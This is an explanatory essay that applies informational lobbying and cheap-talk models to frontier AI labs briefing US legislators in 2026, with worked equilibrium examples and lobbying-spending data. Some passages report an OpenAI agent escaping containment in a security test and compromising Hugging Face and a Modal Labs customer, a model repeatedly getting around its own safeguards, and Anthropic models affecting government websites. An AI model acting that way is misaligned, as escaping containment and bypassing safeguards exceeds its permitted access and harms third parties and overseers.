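# Informational lobbying theory and AI labs' briefings to legislators

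## AI lab briefings and the idea of lobbying as information

Informational lobbying is trying to influence policymakers by changing their beliefs about a policy's consequences, without paying or threatening anyone. Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have modelled it as a conversation between an expert with a stake in the outcome and a decision-maker who knows less. These models seem to fit frontier AI labs, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because the labs regularly brief legislators on technology that legislators cannot easily examine themselves. Nobody appears to have built a formal model of these briefings, so conclusions about the labs have to be inferred from the general theory.

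Sam Altman's visit to Washington in July 2026 had most of the features of informational lobbying. The OpenAI chief executive came to present the company's next models as federal agencies were finishing a framework for reviewing the safety of advanced AI, due on 1 August. On 29 July he met Senators Raphael Warnock, a Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, a Republican, and expected to meet Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, according to Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) adds Senator Jon Husted to the list.

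OpenAI's head of global public affairs, Chris Lehane, had told reporters the week before that the meetings would partly cover the new models' effect on work. *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026) is the fullest account of the pitch and covers the White House leg of the trip. According to this preview, Altman would describe original scientific research, teams of AI agents working together, and a safety record in which the model had repeatedly got around its own safeguards. The centrepiece was the model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946.

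OpenAI wanted speedy approval. Lehane also wanted a single national standard and a process for getting leading models to cybersecurity specialists, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). When asked when the company would release the model, Altman said that was part of what he had come to discuss, and he declined to tell reporters about its new capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026).

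A senator could check some of this. Outside mathematicians had verified the Erdős result, and a staff member could telephone one of them. The rest was harder to check because the model was not publicly available, so there was no independent record to compare with OpenAI's description of its abilities or safeguards. Earlier that month, OpenAI had disclosed that one of its agents had escaped containment during a security test and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI code. The agent also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs. The senators had to rely largely on OpenAI's word about whether it had since fixed the underlying weakness. Altman said the hack came up "a little bit" and was not the focus. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reported that many details of the new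 review process were still confidential in August, so the review did little to help the public judge for itself.

### Exchange and information

One familiar account treats lobbying as an exchange in which a group gives a legislator something the legislator values, usually campaign money, and gets votes or effort in return. AI has plenty of this kind of money. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend without limit) supporting President Trump. Earle (2026), in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*, reports that Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, gave $40 million to a super PAC called Public First Action. An exchange model can explain why such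 gifts might change votes even if every legislator already knows everything about AI, because it doesn't require anyone to learn anything.

In the informational account, the lobbyist tells the legislator something that changes the legislator's beliefs and therefore the decision. In *Formal Theories of Special Interest Influence*, Schnakenberg and Turner (2023) review informational models and two other families. In one of these, the lobbyist provides a legislative subsidy, which is free labour, such as analysis or draft text, for a legislator who already shares the lobbyist's aim. Schnakenberg and Turner expect new insights from work that combines the approaches, which is sensible because a single visit to a Senate office can involve all three.

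The informational account works only if legislators are uncertain about the consequences of policies. Suppose a senator wants the government to test each new model for just long enough to catch serious flaws. If everyone knew that 30 days was the right length, nothing a lab said would change the senator's choice, and the lab would have to rely on money or pressure. But if the right length depends on how capable the next models are, and the lab knows this while the senator does not, then a report from the lab can change the policy. The uncertainty also has to be about consequences rather than goals, because no fact about testing will move a senator who would want the same rule regardless of its effects.

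In informational lobbying theory, the *sender* is the informed party who speaks (here a lab) and the *receiver* is the less informed party who decides (here a legislator). The sender's *bias* is the gap between the policies the two would choose if both knew the facts. If a fully informed senator would choose 30 days of testing and the lab would choose 10, the bias is 20 days toward lighter rules. A biased sender is not necessarily dishonest, since bias measures only the difference in preferences.

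The receiver's belief before the briefing is the *prior* belief, and the belief afterwards is the *updated* belief. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous, and would require government approval before release if that chance were above 25%. The lab always reports "safe" when the model is safe, and the senator believes that it also reports "safe" half the time when the model is dangerous. Out of 100 such models, 70 are safe and produce 70 "safe" reports, while 30 are dangerous and produce 15 more. Since 15 of the 85 "safe" reports are wrong, hearing one lowers the senator's estimate of danger from 30% to about 18%, which is below the cut-off, so the senator drops the approval requirement. The report was an *influential message* because it changed what the receiver did. If the cut-off had been 10%, the same report would have lowered the estimate by just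 as much, but the senator would still have required approval.

This example is unstable, though. If the lab wants to avoid the approval requirement in every case, and sees that reporting "safe" removes it, the lab has no reason to report a dangerous model honestly even half the time. It will always report "safe". A senator who understands this learns nothing from the report, stays at 30% and requires approval. The situation reaches an *equilibrium* only then, because each side is doing the best it can given what the other does, and the receiver's beliefs are correct given how the sender behaves.

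In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much information can survive this pressure when a message takes no effort to send and nobody can check it. Their model was of a general sender and receiver, not a political one. Broadly, the smaller the bias, the more precise the sender's message can be and still be believed. Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel applied the idea to Congress in 1987, with a specialist committee as the sender and the whole chamber as the receiver. They treated the outcome of a law as the policy chosen plus a term that only the committee could learn. They used this to explain why a chamber would ever agree to limit its own power to amend a committee's bill. The limit gives the committee a reason to acquire expertise and share it. In the early 1990s David Austen-Smith made the sender an outside interest group, which could lobby both when a committee drafts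 a bill and when the chamber votes on it. A lab briefing the Senate on its next model, before anyone has settled the rules for that model, seems closest to lobbying at the drafting stage.

### Which way a lab's bias runs

In the standard version of these models, the receiver knows the sender's bias, including its direction, but people disagree about even the direction of AI labs' bias.

People usually suspect that a regulated company will play down danger to avoid costly rules. OpenAI's policy requests fit this suspicion. In *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*, Stanciuc (2026) reported, citing people familiar with Altman's message, that he was in Washington in early June urging Congress to reject any requirement that developers get federal approval before releasing a model. President Trump had just signed an order asking companies to voluntarily hand over models for up to 30 days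 of testing. In July Altman agreed that the government should be able to test models with new levels of capability, but he still did not commit to mandatory vetting.

This is good evidence about which policy OpenAI prefers, but weaker evidence that OpenAI misdescribes the risks. Altman also asked for more money for testing at the Commerce Department, and for government scientists with expertise in cybersecurity and biological weapons. These requests are some evidence against misdescription, because a lab that planned to rely on reassuring legislators would not obviously want the government to be better equipped to assess the risks.

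A complaint about Anthropic fits the same suspicion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a gathering with Trump in late September and did not mention incidents in which Anthropic's models had affected government websites. The company told officials on 8 October and published an account the next evening. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) quotes one official as saying, "They were hiding the ball." Anthropic says it briefed the White House and the affected agencies once its reviews were complete, and the dates are consistent with both accounts.

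Anthropic more often faces the opposite accusation, that it exaggerates the dangers. On 1 July 2026, *Security expert* (Crilly, 2026) reported a security expert's charge that the company's dire warnings about its own AI are "pure hype", and described Anthropic as presenting itself as the responsible company against OpenAI and xAI. On this reading, the warnings also advertise the model, since one that can frighten a government is presumably powerful. Some lawmakers suspect a different motive and think Anthropic uses safety concerns to freeze out competitors. "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors," the former diplomat James Andrew Lewis told Earle.

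Both charges concern motive, and a company with a motive to exaggerate may still be telling the truth. The Hugging Face breach involved OpenAI's agent, not Anthropic's, but it is still hard to reconcile with the view that such warnings are generally empty. Frightening the government is also a risky way to sell a product that the government can restrict. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which temporarily disabled two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

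The bias may also be small, at least on some questions, and labs and legislators may often want the same thing. OpenAI and Anthropic both back a Massachusetts proposal that would make the biggest developers do more to identify catastrophic risks. That burden would fall on the two labs themselves, so the bill would do little to hold back smaller rivals. But a company can support a legislator's bill for its own reasons. Lehane described OpenAI's work with the states as a way to get uniform rules if Congress does not act. Alex Bores, a New York state assemblymember and computer scientist, replied to one of Lehane's posts that OpenAI's proposals are vague and that the company ultimately wants to block states from regulating.

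The labs also differ from one another in their biases. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that in September OpenAI was the most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups worried that the talks would let the industry police itself. A single lab's bias may also vary by question. A lab can gain from a legislator who thinks its models are very capable and well under control, in which case its bias is upward on capability and downward on risk.

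This may be part of what annoys legislators. In October lawmakers complained to Curi that AI executives alternate between promising prosperity and warning of doom, sometimes in the same appearance. Moreno, who had met Altman in July, wrote to Amodei that month to object to "panic-inducing commentary". The executives could be sincere, because a technology can be both promising and dangerous. But while a legislator can adjust upwards for a speaker known to always understate risk, they can't correct for a speaker when they don't know which way that speaker leans.

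### The scale of contact, and what the filings leave out

Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, by Bloomberg Government's count, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter. This figure is both too broad and too narrow to measure how much the labs talk to Congress. It covers any filing by an outside firm that matches a list of keywords, including "robotics", "GPU" and "autonomous cars", and firms do not have to separate their AI income from the rest. It also includes spending by the labs' opponents, such as the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI companies and paid lobbyists more than $1 million. But it leaves out what companies report for in-house lobbying.

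In their lobbying filings for the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic reported spending $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, each a company record at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to the reform group Issue One. Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025.

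POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip-maker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter, 61% more than a year before and 23% more than in the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million, so combining the watchdog group POGO's series with Issue One's would be a mistake. The labs still spend less than the largest technology companies. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

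These numbers come from mandatory reports under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which list the lobbyists, topics and sums. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Anthropic's second-quarter disclosures cover export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and show contact with both chambers of Congress, the White House and the Commerce and Treasury Departments. The disclosures do not include positions or factual claims on any of these topics.

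In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier tried to work out from such reports what companies lobby about, with mixed results. One filing from late 2024 shows Microsoft paying $60,000 to a firm called West Front Strategies. A single entry covers artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance. A reader cannot tell which of these the lobbyists discussed at length, which they mentioned in passing, or whose offices they visited. The word "safety" may refer either to protecting children online or to AI systems that escape control. Some paid advice never appears in a filing. The lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners works on AI messaging for TurbineOne, a defence company, but has not registered to lobby for it, so the fees stay private.

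Spending figures are at least the right kind of data for testing the exchange account. They are a poor substitute for the data needed to test the informational account, because a conversation that costs almost nothing may persuade a legislator when an expensive campaign does not. To test the informational account, a researcher would need to know what the sender knew and said, what the receiver believed beforehand, and what the receiver then did. OpenAI's filing for the summer of 2026 can show how much the company spent and which subjects it raised, but not what Altman told Warnock about the new model.

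## Unverifiable claims: how much a biased lab can tell a legislator

A senator who cannot check a lab's claims can still learn something from them if the lab's bias is small enough. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that a biased sender's message then always reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

Most later work uses one simple case of their model. The *state*, the fact that only the sender knows, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the policy to equal the state, and the sender wants it to equal the state plus a bias, b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the policy it wanted and the one it got, so a large miss is much worse than a small one.

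The testing example fits this case. Suppose the right length of testing for a new model could be anything from 0 to 100 days, and only the lab knows the right number. The lab wants 5 fewer days of testing than the senator would choose, which is a bias of 0.05 toward lighter rules.

### Why exact claims collapse into ranges

If the senator believed any number the lab gave, the lab would say 55 days when the right length is 60. A senator who knows the lab's bias would add 5 days back, but then the lab would do better by saying 50, so the senator would have to add 10, and so on. The lab always wants to understate the number by more than the senator corrects for, so exact numbers cannot stay believable.

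Rough claims can be credible, because a false one would move the policy further than the lab wants. Suppose the lab can say only "short", "medium" or "long", and the senator responds with 27, 70 or 93 days. If the right length is 60 days, the lab wants 55. Saying "medium" gets it 70 days, which is 15 too many, while "short" gets it 27 days, which is 28 too few, so the lab truthfully says "medium".

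The ranges behind these three words are 0 to 53 days, 53 to 87 and 87 to 100, and the senator's responses are their midpoints. The boundaries have to fall where the lab is indifferent between two neighbouring messages, which means that the policy it wants is halfway between the two responses. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, works through the algebra for a sender who wants less than the receiver. The more common version has a sender who wants more. If aᵢ is the i-th boundary, or cutoff, indifference there requires

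aᵢ + b = ½[(aᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ)/2 + (aᵢ + aᵢ₊₁)/2],

which simplifies to

aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + 4b.

So each range is longer than the one below it by 4b. If N ranges fill the scale from 0 to 1, the cutoffs are aᵢ = i/N + 2bi(i − N). The first range has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which is positive only if 2N(N − 1)b < 1, and this limits how many ranges there can be. The variance of the receiver's uncertainty starts at 1/12 and averages 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3 after the message.

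For b = 0.05, three ranges are possible because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, but four are not, because 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2. The message reduces the variance by 81%, from 0.0833 to about 0.0159. The same formulas give the other rows.

| Bias (b) | Most ranges possible | Cutoffs | Variance removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 81% |
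| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

A bias of 0.2 is the 20-day gap between the lab that wanted 10 days of testing and the senator who wanted 30. For a lab that wants less testing, the cutoff is at 90 days instead of 10, so the lab can credibly reveal only whether the right length is above or below 90 days. The senator sets 95 days if it is above and 45 if it is below. When the right length is 30 days, both sides lose. The senator overshoots by 15 days, and the lab gets 45 days of testing instead of the 30 it would have got if the senator could have believed an honest report.

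The lab's bias also doesn't pull policy in its favour on average. The senator sets 45 days nine times in ten and 95 days one time in ten, which averages 50, the same number they would have chosen without a briefing. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, note that the sender's expected loss equals the receiver's plus b², so anything that makes the message more informative helps both. If lobbying of this kind tilts policy towards the labs, at least one of the model's assumptions must be wrong.

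The table shows the best case for a single message. There is always another equilibrium in which the lab's words carry no information and the senator ignores them. Crawford and Sobel showed that, before the sender learns the state, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most ranges, but nothing guarantees that they will reach it. Chen, Goltsman and colleagues (2017), in *Straight Talk*, found that a long exchange can improve on a single message for biases between 1/8 and about 0.35, so a meeting with questions might be useful where a letter would not be.

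### Vague reassurances and precise warnings

In an AI lab's briefing, the state is the true risk of a model and the policy is the strictness of the rules. If the lab wants laxer rules than the legislator does, the long ranges are at the low-risk end. With a bias of 0.05, the lab's most reassuring message covers risks from 0 to 0.53, while its most alarming one covers only 0.87 to 1. "The risk is low" is therefore consistent with more than half of all possible risks, but the legislator can take "the risk is very high" almost at face value, because that message goes against the lab's preference for laxer rules.

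If a lab gains from alarm, the cutoffs move to 0.13 and 0.47, so its reassurances become precise and its warnings become vague. Two senators who disagree about the direction of a lab's bias could therefore reasonably give the same warning different weight.

How vague a report is depends on how much the senator can conclude from it, and has little to do with its wording. Dean remarks that the sender might as well use the names of football teams as messages. A reassuring report may run to 200 pages and give risks to two decimal places, but if the lab would have written much the same report for any risk below 0.53, the senator learns only that the risk is below 0.53.

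If OpenAI prefers lighter rules, then by this logic its admission of the Hugging Face breach deserves more weight than any assurance that it had fixed the weakness. But the admission is weaker evidence of candour than it looks, because Hugging Face might have revealed the breach anyway.

All of this depends on policy being adjustable by degrees. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that no information gets through if there are only two actions and the sender always wants the same one, as in the earlier example of a lab that always wants to avoid an approval requirement. A senator may therefore learn more by asking how long testing should last than by asking whether to require approval, provided the lab itself would want longer testing for a more dangerous model.

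### Lobbying the draft and lobbying the vote

Crawford and Sobel's receiver makes the decision alone. *Information and Influence* (Austen-Smith 1992, published in the *American Journal of Political Science* in 1993) splits the decision between a committee, which drafts a bill, and a House, which votes on the bill without amending it. The outcome of a law is y = q − t, where q is the policy (Austen-Smith calls it b, which already stands for bias here). In the testing example, q could be the amount of testing the law requires, t the amount the model needs, and y the margin of safety left over. Everyone has a preferred y, but at the start nobody knows t, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

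The game then runs as follows:

1. The lobbyist privately learns the price of finding out t. The price is also equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.
2. The lobbyist decides whether to pay. The legislators do not see this decision.
3. The lobbyist decides whether to lobby the committee. If it does, it can prove that it is informed, for instance by showing its accounts, but it can't prove what it found.
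4. The committee proposes a policy.
5. The lobbyist may lobby the House, which knows whether the lobbyist approached the committee but not what it said there.
6. The House chooses between the proposal and existing law.

A lobbyist that has learned nothing cannot prove its ignorance, because a lack of documents doesn't show that it knows nothing. It gains nothing from appearing before the committee, so it doesn't appear. When the committee hears from nobody, it therefore cannot tell whether the lobbyist is uninformed or is withholding what it knows.

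The committee can do more with a lobbyist's information than the House can. The committee can propose any number, so almost any change in its beliefs changes the draft. The House can only accept or reject the draft, so whatever the lobbyist says amounts to "vote yes" or "vote no". A speech to the House may therefore inform it without changing its vote.

A lobbyist that the committee won't listen to can still influence the vote. In one of Austen-Smith's examples, the committee wants an outcome of 0.4, the House wants 0 and the lobbyist wants −0.15. The lobbyist's preference is too far from the committee's for it to affect the draft, so the committee proposes 0.55 when existing law is 0.45. But the lobbyist's preference is close to the House's. Whenever the lobbyist learns that t is below 0.65, it urges a "no" vote, and the House, which now expects t to be about 0.33, keeps existing law. Similarly,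 a lab whose preferences on AI rules are far from the drafting committee's might be able to defeat a bill even if it could not influence the draft.

#### How doubt about the lobbyist's knowledge helps

Austen-Smith's most surprising result is that lobbying can affect the draft across a wider gap in preferences when the committee is unsure whether the lobbyist is informed. In that case, the lobbyist's and the committee's preferred outcomes must differ by less than 1/2. If the committee can implement any policy it likes and knows that the lobbyist is informed, the limit is 1/4, as in the table above.

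In Example 1, the committee's preferred outcome is 0.125 and the lobbyist's is 0.5, a gap of 0.375. Without a lobbyist, the committee would expect t to be 0.5 and propose 0.625.

Suppose first that the committee knows the lobbyist is informed. The committee would then take silence as a sign that t is very low and propose a policy close to 0.125. Even a lobbyist that had found t to be 0 would want a policy of 0.5, so it would do better by lobbying and getting about 0.625. Every lobbyist therefore lobbies, whatever it has found, and the committee learns nothing.

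Now suppose the committee is unsure whether the lobbyist knows t. The lobbyist buys the information only if the price is below 0.0603, so a silent lobbyist is nearly always uninformed, and the committee responds to silence by lowering its proposal only slightly, from 0.625 to 0.6207. If the lobbyist comes, the committee proposes 0.7069. A lobbyist that finds t below 0.1638 prefers 0.6207 and stays silent, while one that finds a higher t lobbies. All those that lobby deliver the same message, so the committee learns only that t is above 0.1638, which it infers from the decision to lobby. It therefore expects t to be 0.5819, and adding its own 0.125 gives 0.7069.

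The limit of 1/2 follows from the same reasoning. Silence is informative only if a lobbyist that finds t to be 0 prefers silence. A committee that hears nothing proposes roughly its own preferred outcome plus 1/2, so the lobbyist's preferred outcome cannot exceed the committee's by more than about 1/2.

A gap below 1/2 guarantees the possibility of influential lobbying only when existing law is so far from what the House wants that the House will accept the committee's favourite policy. In Example 1, that means existing law at or below −0.125, or at or above 1.125. Between those points the gap still has to be below 1/2, but that may not be enough.

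Austen-Smith's second example is closer to the case of a lab that wants lighter rules than the committee does, whereas the lobbyist in Example 1 wants stricter ones. The committee wants 0.075 and the lobbyist wants −0.3. The committee proposes 0.4931 if the lobbyist comes and 0.5794 if it doesn't. An informed lobbyist stays away when t is above 0.8363, but its absence is only very weak evidence of danger.

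Blume and colleagues get the same range of biases, from 1/4 to 1/2, by letting some messages get lost. They trace the idea to Roger Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. If no pigeon comes, the receiver cannot tell whether the sender had nothing to report or the pigeon got lost, and this doubt lets the sender communicate honestly.

The higher limit probably doesn't apply to AI labs' claims about the general abilities of their own models, since everyone assumes that a lab knows them. It may apply to the results of a particular test, such as one for whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because legislators may not know whether the lab has run it. A lab that raises the subject shows that it has run the test, but one that says nothing may have found something bad or may never have run it.

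### Hearing several labs, or a lab and its critic

A senator who distrusts one lab could listen to another. In *A Model of Expertise*, Krishna and Morgan (2001) study a decision-maker who consults two perfectly informed experts in turn, with the second hearing what the first said. With this setup, the experts never reveal everything. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting both is no better than consulting only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and adding a round of rebuttal can sometimes get them to reveal everything.

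A committee may learn no more from a panel of five labs that all want lighter rules than it would from the least biased of them alone, but adding a well-informed critic could teach it a good deal.

A senator who consults two labs can get around the first half of that conclusion. Suppose both labs want less testing than the senator does, and they report separately and at the same time. The senator promises to adopt whichever number is higher. If one lab reports the true 60 days, the other gains nothing by saying 50, because the senator will still choose 60, and saying 70 would only hurt it. So both may as well tell the truth.

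But this works only if both labs know exactly the same fact and don't coordinate. If both say 55, they both get what they want. In *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, Lu (2017) looked for equilibria that survive small errors in what the senders observe. Lu found that in these equilibria several senders reveal only part of the truth, as a single sender does. Lu advises consulting senders whose biases are small and opposite.

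For AI, the harder condition to meet is that the second expert must know the facts. OpenAI doesn't know the results of Anthropic's unreleased tests, and a safety group may know neither lab's. A critic without access to a model can usefully question a lab's reasoning or point to earlier failures, but lacks the knowledge that Krishna and Morgan's theorem assumes the second expert has. Giving outside testers access would bring the situation closer to the one in the theorem.

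The labs also don't always share a bias. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, split over the Senate Commerce Committee's talks. A senator who heard both on that question may have been closer to hearing two experts with opposing biases than two with the same bias.

In a 1992 model by David Austen-Smith and John Wright, as Rasmusen describes it, a legislator has to work out which of two policies will win re-election. Two opposing lobbyists can each pay to learn what voters want. The legislator sees whether they have paid, and each lobbyist then decides whether to lobby. Sloof (1997), in *Competitive lobbying for a legislator's vote*, found that the original analysis had wrongly equated being informed with being informative. The main conclusion still held after the correction. Often only one of the two groups lobbies, and it is usually the one that the legislator was initially inclined to decide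 against. The favoured group doesn't have to lobby unless it needs to answer the other.

Counting meetings is a poor way to measure influence. In Austen-Smith and Wright's model, a senator who already leans towards light rules would get visits mainly from the labs' critics, so few visits from labs could mean that the labs are winning. But the lobbyists in the model are fighting over one vote, while labs also visit offices to build relationships and follow what is going on.

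### How well the assumptions hold

The least realistic assumption is probably that the senator knows the lab's bias. Communication can still work when the senator is unsure of it. Blume and colleagues describe a variant by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the sender may be biased upward or may share the receiver's preferences exactly. A sender who shares them can fully reveal low states, because a biased sender would have little reason to imitate a low report. By the same logic, if a lab either wants laxer rules or is on the senator's side, its gravest warnings should be the easiest to believe. But if the senator can't tell whether the lab gains from reassurance or from alarm, neither its gravest warnings nor its strongest reassurances have this advantage.

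New information can also change the gap. In *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication*, Kishishita and Tsujita (2026) study an employee who wants more ambitious projects than the manager does, especially when the employee's potential is high. A public assessment that shows high potential helps the manager directly, but it also widens the disagreement and makes the employee's other claims less credible. They show that withholding some of the assessment can lead to better decisions when the conflict is moderate, but not when it is very small or very large. If news that a model is commercially valuable makes its developer more eager to release it quickly, the developer's claims about that model's risks may become less informative for the same reason.

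Real briefings cover more than one dimension, which can help the listener. Suppose a lab wants less testing overall but doesn't care how regulators divide it between cybersecurity and biological risks. A senator may learn little from the lab's claims about how much testing is needed, but the lab has no reason to lie about which risk is greater. The senator could therefore ask it to rank the risks. This would fail if one kind of testing delayed a model's release more than the other.

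The result that bias leaves average policy unchanged depends on the senator correcting for the bias perfectly. A senator who takes a reported 55 days at face value when the truth is 60 gives the lab exactly what it wants. Senders don't behave as the theory requires either. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in laboratory experiments reveal less as the conflict grows, but frequently still reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows. The paper's own experiment put eight language models in the sender's role. The models mostly reported the true state plus their bias, so a receiver who knew the bias could subtract it. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. Professional lobbyists have more practice and more at stake than either group, so it is unclear how far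 these findings apply to them.

Moreno de Barreda (2010) found in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* that an expert's message can become less informative when the decision-maker has a private signal about the state. This is a drawback to weigh against the benefits of expert staff in Congress, but I wouldn't expect it to outweigh them where staff can examine the evidence themselves, because they would then depend less on the lab's word.

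Finally, the basic model has the two sides meet once, while labs return to Congress repeatedly. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) considers a sender and receiver who meet repeatedly and can renegotiate their understanding. The sender can then tell the truth in exchange for a compromise policy from the receiver. If both sides have equal stakes and the same loss function, the compromise never favours the sender. In the testing example, a lab that honestly reports that 30 days is right might get 22 days of testing, but would not get 12.

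Concern for reputation can make a sender honest even without a bargain. Blume and colleagues cite a model by Wojciech Olszewski in which the listener also has private information and the sender might be someone who always tells the truth. If the sender cares enough about seeming honest, it reveals everything it knows. A lab that faces years of hearings has some reason to care, but its reputation can suffer only if legislators eventually learn whether its claims were true. They will learn that a safeguard failed if the failure causes a public incident, but a lab that overstated a risk can always say its precautions worked.

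## What makes a claim believable: costs, proof and the choice of test

Cheap talk limits a biased lab to rough claims because it costs the lab nothing and nobody can check it. A lab may be able to convey more if it pays to speak, shows evidence it couldn't have faked, or runs a test whose result it can't control. Whether these work depends on details that a legislator can easily miss in a briefing.

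### When spending is informative

An expense makes a claim more believable if a sender whose claim was false would be less willing to pay it. Jan Potters and Frans van Winden modeled lobbying this way in 1992. The senator in the earlier example sees a 30% chance that a new model is dangerous and requires government approval if the chance is above 25%. Suppose that avoiding the requirement is worth $10 million to a lab with a safe model, but only $4 million to a lab with a dangerous one, because it would soon have to withdraw the model anyway. If a lobbying campaign costs $6 million, only a lab with a safe model will pay for it. So if the lab runs the campaign, the senator can drop the requirement, whatever the lobbyists say.

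A $2 million campaign is less informative, because a lab with a dangerous model would also pay for it if it always persuaded the senator. In equilibrium, a lab with a safe model always campaigns, and one with a dangerous model does so about 78% of the time. After a campaign, the senator's belief is exactly at the 25% cut-off, and the senator gives way half the time. A 50% chance of $4 million is worth $2 million, the cost of the campaign, so a lab with a dangerous model gains nothing by campaigning more or less often.

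All of this depends on the lab with the safe model having more to gain. If the lab with the dangerous model stood to gain $10 million and the lab with the safe model only $4 million, any campaign expensive enough to deter the first would also deter the second, so a campaign could not reassure the senator. That may be the more realistic case for AI, since a lab with a dangerous model has the most to fear from a government review.

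A sender can also persuade by destroying its own money. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites a result by David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks that a sender who can burn enough money can reveal everything it knows. In the testing example, the lab wants 5 fewer days than the senator does, a bias (b) of 0.05. Slightly understating the right length gains the lab 2b per unit of understatement, so the amount it burns has to rise at that rate as its reported number falls. To prove that the right length is t, it must burn 2b(1 − t). If 30 days is right (t = 0.3), that is 0.07, which hurts the lab as much as a policy 26 days away from the one it wanted. On average, the lab loses almost three times as much this way as it does by making rough claims without burning money.

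In Kartik's own model, lying itself hurts the sender, for instance because an audit might expose the lie. Senders still almost always exaggerate. Receivers expect this and discount what they hear, so a sender who told the truth would look worse than it really was. The more lying hurts the sender, the closer the claims come to the truth.

Interest groups can also pay for access to a legislator. In Susanne Lohmann's model of competing interest groups, a group whose interests match those of the legislator's constituents gets access for free and reports truthfully, while a group with opposed interests has to pay before the legislator will believe it. Payment means almost the opposite in David Austen-Smith's 1995 model of contributions and access, where a group can give money to show that its preferences are close enough to the legislator's for its advice to be useful.

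In the model in *Endogenous Informational Lobbying* (Austen-Smith, 1997), the legislator often charges moderates, whose preferred policy depends on the facts, more for access than extremists, who want the same policy whatever the facts are. The legislator does this despite agreeing with the moderates and gaining almost nothing from hearing the extremists. So an observer can't tell from a large contribution alone whether a lab is the legislator's ally or opponent. Anthropic's $40 million is even harder to interpret because it went to a super PAC, not to a legislator.

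### Coxon's equity and Amodei's delay

Jacob Coxon issued a warning about AI at personal cost. On 8 September 2026, the Anthropic researcher announced his resignation on X and warned that AI's developers sincerely think it could wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. He had been at the company for four months and left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*.

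Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) also reports the suspicion that such warnings are advertising. The sacrifice is good evidence against this. Someone who thought the danger was a sales pitch would probably have waited two months for the shares, which would be worth less to someone who expected a catastrophe within a few years. Coxon still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, so he had not given up his whole stake in the industry. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, which is unlikely to promote either.

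Coxon told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he feared the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. His warning was therefore mostly a forecast. Giving up equity can show that someone is sincere, but it doesn't make their forecasts more accurate. Legislators are also more likely to hear from researchers who resign in alarm than from those who stay because they aren't worried, although several current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon.

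*Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action. One senior Democrat on a committee, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong. In this lawmaker's experience, making such extreme predictions usually makes people less believable.

A lawmaker who hears a warning can rationally trust the speaker less and worry more at the same time. Suppose the lawmaker initially gives the warning a 2% chance of being true. Of the people who might issue it, 80% are careful and would issue it only if it were true, while the other 20% would issue it either way. Once someone issues it, the chance that the speaker is careful falls from 80% to about 7%, but the chance that the warning is true rises from 2% to about 9%. Giving up equity would not restore the speaker's credibility here, because a sincere alarmist would give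 it up too.

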